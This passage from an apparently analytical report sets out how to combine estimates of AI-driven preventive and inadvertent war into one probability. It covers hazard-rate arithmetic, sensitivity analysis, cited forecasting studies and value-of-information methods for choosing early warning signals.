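After sorting the wars by route, the analyst has to combine the routes into one estimate. Adding their probabilities would count some futures twice, because only one route can start the first war. If a preventive war breaks out in 2030, for example, an accident in 2033 can no longer start the first war. The analyst can add the routes' hazard rates instead, because each rate already assumes that no war has begun by any route.

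Adding up a route's hazard rates over the whole period gives its cumulative hazard. The chance of at least one war is then

1 − e^(−(H₀ + Hₚ + Hᵢ)),

where e is about 2.718, H₀ is the cumulative hazard without AI, and Hₚ and Hᵢ are what AI adds through preventive war and inadvertent escalation.

Suppose H₀ is 0.055, which is Clare's baseline of 0.55% a year over ten years, and that Hₚ is 0.03 and Hᵢ is 0.02, both invented values. The sum is 0.105, so the chance of war over the decade is about 10.0%, compared with 5.4% without AI. AI therefore adds about 4.6 percentage points, and the AI multiplier is 0.105/0.055, or about 1.9.

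Adding the three separate probabilities instead would give 10.3%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the risk. If all three hazards were ten times larger, adding the probabilities would give 86%, when the correct answer is 65%.

Wars that start by the two AI routes make up 4.7 points of the 10.0%, slightly more than the 4.6 points that AI adds. The 0.1-point difference comes from futures in which an AI-driven war comes first but another war would have broken out later in the decade anyway.

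Hᵢ is a net figure, so it would be negative if AI prevented more accidental wars than it caused.

The total for the decade is the same whenever the danger comes, so a single multiplier doesn't show the timing. Suppose the whole preventive hazard falls in years four to six, while the inadvertent hazard rises in equal steps to ten times its first-year level. The AI multiplier is then 1.1 for the first three years, 3.1 for the next three and 1.6 for the last four. A government that planned for the average of 1.9 throughout would be badly prepared for years four to six.

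### When fear makes accidents more dangerous

Simply adding the hazards of deliberate and inadvertent war assumes that the conditions driving one don't affect the other. But a government that fears its rival is about to pull ahead will probably interpret a collision at sea or a strange radar signal less generously. It may also see an incident as a reason to fight now, while it still can.

Suppose such a fear is present in four of the ten years and triples the chance that an incident grows into war. If the 0.02 came from calm years, the inadvertent hazard is 0.02 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), or 0.036. The total chance of war is then 11.4% rather than 10.0%, and AI adds 6.0 points rather than 4.6. Even careful estimates of each route, if made separately, would miss almost a quarter of AI's contribution.

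The same fear could affect disputes that have nothing to do with AI. If it also raised the baseline rate by a quarter in those four years, the total would reach 11.9%. But fear can also make governments more careful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Adding the hazards understates the risk only if the accident estimate leaves out the effect of fear. Suppose instead that the accident estimate of 0.02 is an average over fearful and calm futures. Half the futures are fearful, with a preventive hazard of 0.06 and an inadvertent hazard of 0.03, and the other half are calm, with hazards of 0 and 0.01. The average chance of war is 9.9%, slightly below the 10.0% from addition, because both hazards are higher in the fearful futures. An analyst therefore needs to know which years or futures the accident estimate describes before correcting it for fear.

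*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) shows how hard it is to include such interactions. In the study, 20 experts and forecasters gave a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The study connects eight possible triggers to that outcome with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In the network, each trigger affects the chance of an exchange only by making the United States more likely to deploy nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with such a deployment and 1.1% without one. If China took control of Taiwan, the chance of deployment would be 38%, so the chance of an exchange would be 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%, or 2.0%.

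This structure implausibly implies that, if the United States deploys no nuclear weapons to the region, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 1.1% whether or not China has just conquered Taiwan. Hu and his co-authors warn that several crises at once could be much more dangerous than the "additive sum" of separate ones. Their network also leaves out cyber operations and early-warning failures, two of the ways AI seems most likely to matter.

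### Which inputs move the total most

The next table varies one input of the ten-year case at a time. The baseline ranges from 0.4% to 2% a year, the rates under Clare's two hypotheses. The other ranges are judgements. The low preventive figure fits the view of someone who shares Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence, and the high one fits the view of someone who expects rivals to attack AI projects. The inadvertent figure ranges from a small net reduction in risk to roughly the result if AI errors grow by 30% a year. Fear of a power shift, again present for four years, either halves the chance that an incident grows into war or multiplies it by up to five.

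| Input | Range over ten years | Total chance of war | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hazard | 0.04 to 0.20 | 8.6% to 22.1% | 4.7 to 4.0 points |
| Preventive hazard | 0.005 to 0.10 | 7.7% to 16.1% | 2.3 to 10.7 points |
| Inadvertent hazard | −0.005 to 0.08 | 7.7% to 15.2% | 2.3 to 9.9 points |
| Effect of fear on escalation | × 0.5 to × 5 | 9.6% to 12.8% | 4.3 to 7.5 points |

The estimated total chance of war is most sensitive to the baseline, followed by the preventive hazard, the inadvertent hazard and the effect of fear. AI's estimated contribution is most sensitive to the preventive hazard and least sensitive to the baseline.

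The baseline has little effect on AI's contribution because the estimate adds the AI routes to it. If AI instead multiplied every baseline by 1.9, its contribution would rise from 3.4 points with the lowest baseline to 13.6 with the highest. The choice between adding and multiplying can therefore affect the result more than any single input.

Another way to rank inputs is to cut each one by 1% and see how much the total falls. In the ten-year case, it falls by about 0.5% when the baseline is cut, 0.3% for the preventive hazard and 0.2% for the inadvertent hazard. This ranking shows where a policy would help most, whereas the table shows where better knowledge would help most.

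Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, used the same measure in three workshops with 36 experts. The experts started with imaginary crises in which 25 people had died. They then estimated the chance of each step up to a nuclear attack on an American state, including jumps that skipped steps. For one crisis with China, their estimates of that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The ranking of the steps was nevertheless fairly consistent between workshops. Steps near the top of the ladder had the largest effects, partly because most participants expected escalation to pass through them.

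Disagreements that large change a sum less than they change a product. In the ten-year case, an expert who thought the preventive hazard was a billion times smaller than 0.03 would lower the total only to 7.2%. If the estimate were instead made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, the same opinion about one step would reduce it to almost zero.

### What new evidence could narrow

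In each method, one input affects the estimate of AI's contribution the most, and some of these inputs are much easier to learn about than others.

| Method | Input that matters most | Could new evidence narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline times AI multiplier | The multiplier | Very little, because no past wars show AI's effect |
| Chained conditional decomposition | The chance that an attack on an AI project leads to war | Partly; governments may learn how rivals respond to sabotage, but hardly anything about missile strikes |
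| Conditioning on AGI date and takeoff speed | The AGI date for the next decade, then the rise in the war rate | Yes for the date, within a few years; hardly for the rise |
| Modelling leaders' beliefs | How many leaders fear ruin more than nuclear retaliation | Somewhat, from budgets and surveys of officials, though China is hard to study |
| Estimating inadvertent war | The number of dangerous AI errors | Yes, if armed forces keep and share records |
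| Adding the routes | The preventive hazard | Only as far as the chain or the study of beliefs can narrow it |

Evidence helps most with inputs that describe AI rather than war. Forecasters can check whether AGI has arrived by a given date, and a military can count an AI system's errors every month. Evidence helps less in predicting how a government would act on the edge of nuclear war. Kwong and his co-authors conclude that their experts disagreed because of unanswered, and perhaps unanswerable, questions about how escalation works. They found no relationship between the experts' fields and their estimates, so choosing a different kind of expert may not help.

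More specialists would be hard to find anyway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the fields it could harm. Participants suggested using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that their skill would carry over to such new and technical subjects.

New evidence can also mislead experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends updating experts' estimates by Bayes' rule as data come in, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Anyone asked in late 2026 about accidental war will probably have the Chinese ship in mind. One precaution is to ask them how many near misses they would have expected before they heard about the ship.

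### Finding informative early signals

Even if an input can't be measured, a near-term event might reasonably change someone's estimate of it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events for a different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, usually asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise the interviewee's estimate of the risk. Each interview produced a conditional tree, with each branch showing how the chance of extinction would change if a particular event happened.

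The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast. From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty its answer should remove on average:

U(p) − qU(p₁) − (1 − q)U(p₀).

Here p is the current chance of the final outcome, q is the chance that the signal appears, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the outcome with and without the signal. U(x) measures uncertainty as −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%.

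The same formula works for signals of war. In the invented examples below, the current chance of a great-power war by 2036 is 10%.

| Possible signal by 2028 | Chance of the signal | Chance of war if it appears | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US president calls AI a race with China | 95% | 10.1% | 0.03% |
| A government publicly accuses a rival of sabotaging an AI data centre | 10% | 30% | 5.5% |
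| A great power fires missiles at a rival's data centre | 1% | 70% | 3.2% |

A missile strike would be the most alarming of these events, but the accusation is a more useful signal because it is ten times as likely. Real forecasts show a similar pattern. In a survey by Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median participant thought a Russia-NATO conflict would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert gave such a conflict a 5% chance by 2030. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk and gave an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. On those figures, knowing whether China will invade Taiwan would be about twice as informative as knowing whether Russia and NATO will fight.

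The conditional-tree questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because only eight people judged most of the questions and one enthusiastic forecaster could raise a question's score substantially. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

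*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by measuring how far betting prices moved. Eight AI models proposed signals for 293 questions about world events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. More capable models scored higher, so newer models may do better. Betting prices would be less useful for a war ten years away, because they respond mostly to news that matters sooner.

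The wording of a signal can matter as much as the choice of event. On one question about stolen jewels from the Louvre, a signal that required an arrest scored 0.135 bits. One that also required charges scored 0.002, because the charges came four days after the arrests, when prices had already moved. Similarly, a signal that required the Pentagon to confirm an AI error might come long after the press had reported the error.

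People who disagree will also want to watch for different things. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI learned most from questions about whether researchers could align AI with human aims, while sceptics wanted to see real harm. For war, someone who expects a preventive attack might watch for threats against AI projects, and someone who expects an accident might watch for more cases like that of the Chinese ship.

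### Asking experts about connected inputs

Asking about each signal separately doesn't show how the signals affect the risk together. McCaslin and her co-authors took four of the best signals and asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no. For each combination, the forecasters estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. This method doesn't assume that the signals are independent, but the number of combinations doubles with each added signal, reaching 1,024 for ten signals.

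Other studies use less detailed methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has one group of experts estimate every input, because thinking about one input helps them estimate the others. This should make the estimates more consistent, but any bias the group shares will affect all of them. Analysts can also use a copula, a mathematical function that links separate ranges of estimates so that, for example, a high preventive hazard usually comes with a high inadvertent one. The experts then have to judge how strong the link is, which may be harder than estimating either hazard.

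*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as panelists because human panels are too slow and expensive for risk models with hundreds of connected inputs. It mainly tests them on cybersecurity, where their answers can be checked against published benchmarks. Great-power war has no such benchmarks, so language models might repeat the same mistake across all their estimates.

The ten-year case needs far fewer questions. A panel could consider whether either government fears a decisive shift in power and whether a dangerous AI incident occurs. The panelists would estimate the chance of each of the four combinations and the chance of war in each. If they put the chance of war after an incident at 1% when neither government had this fear and 3% when at least one did, and judged the risk negligible without an incident, their estimates would produce the tripling assumed earlier.
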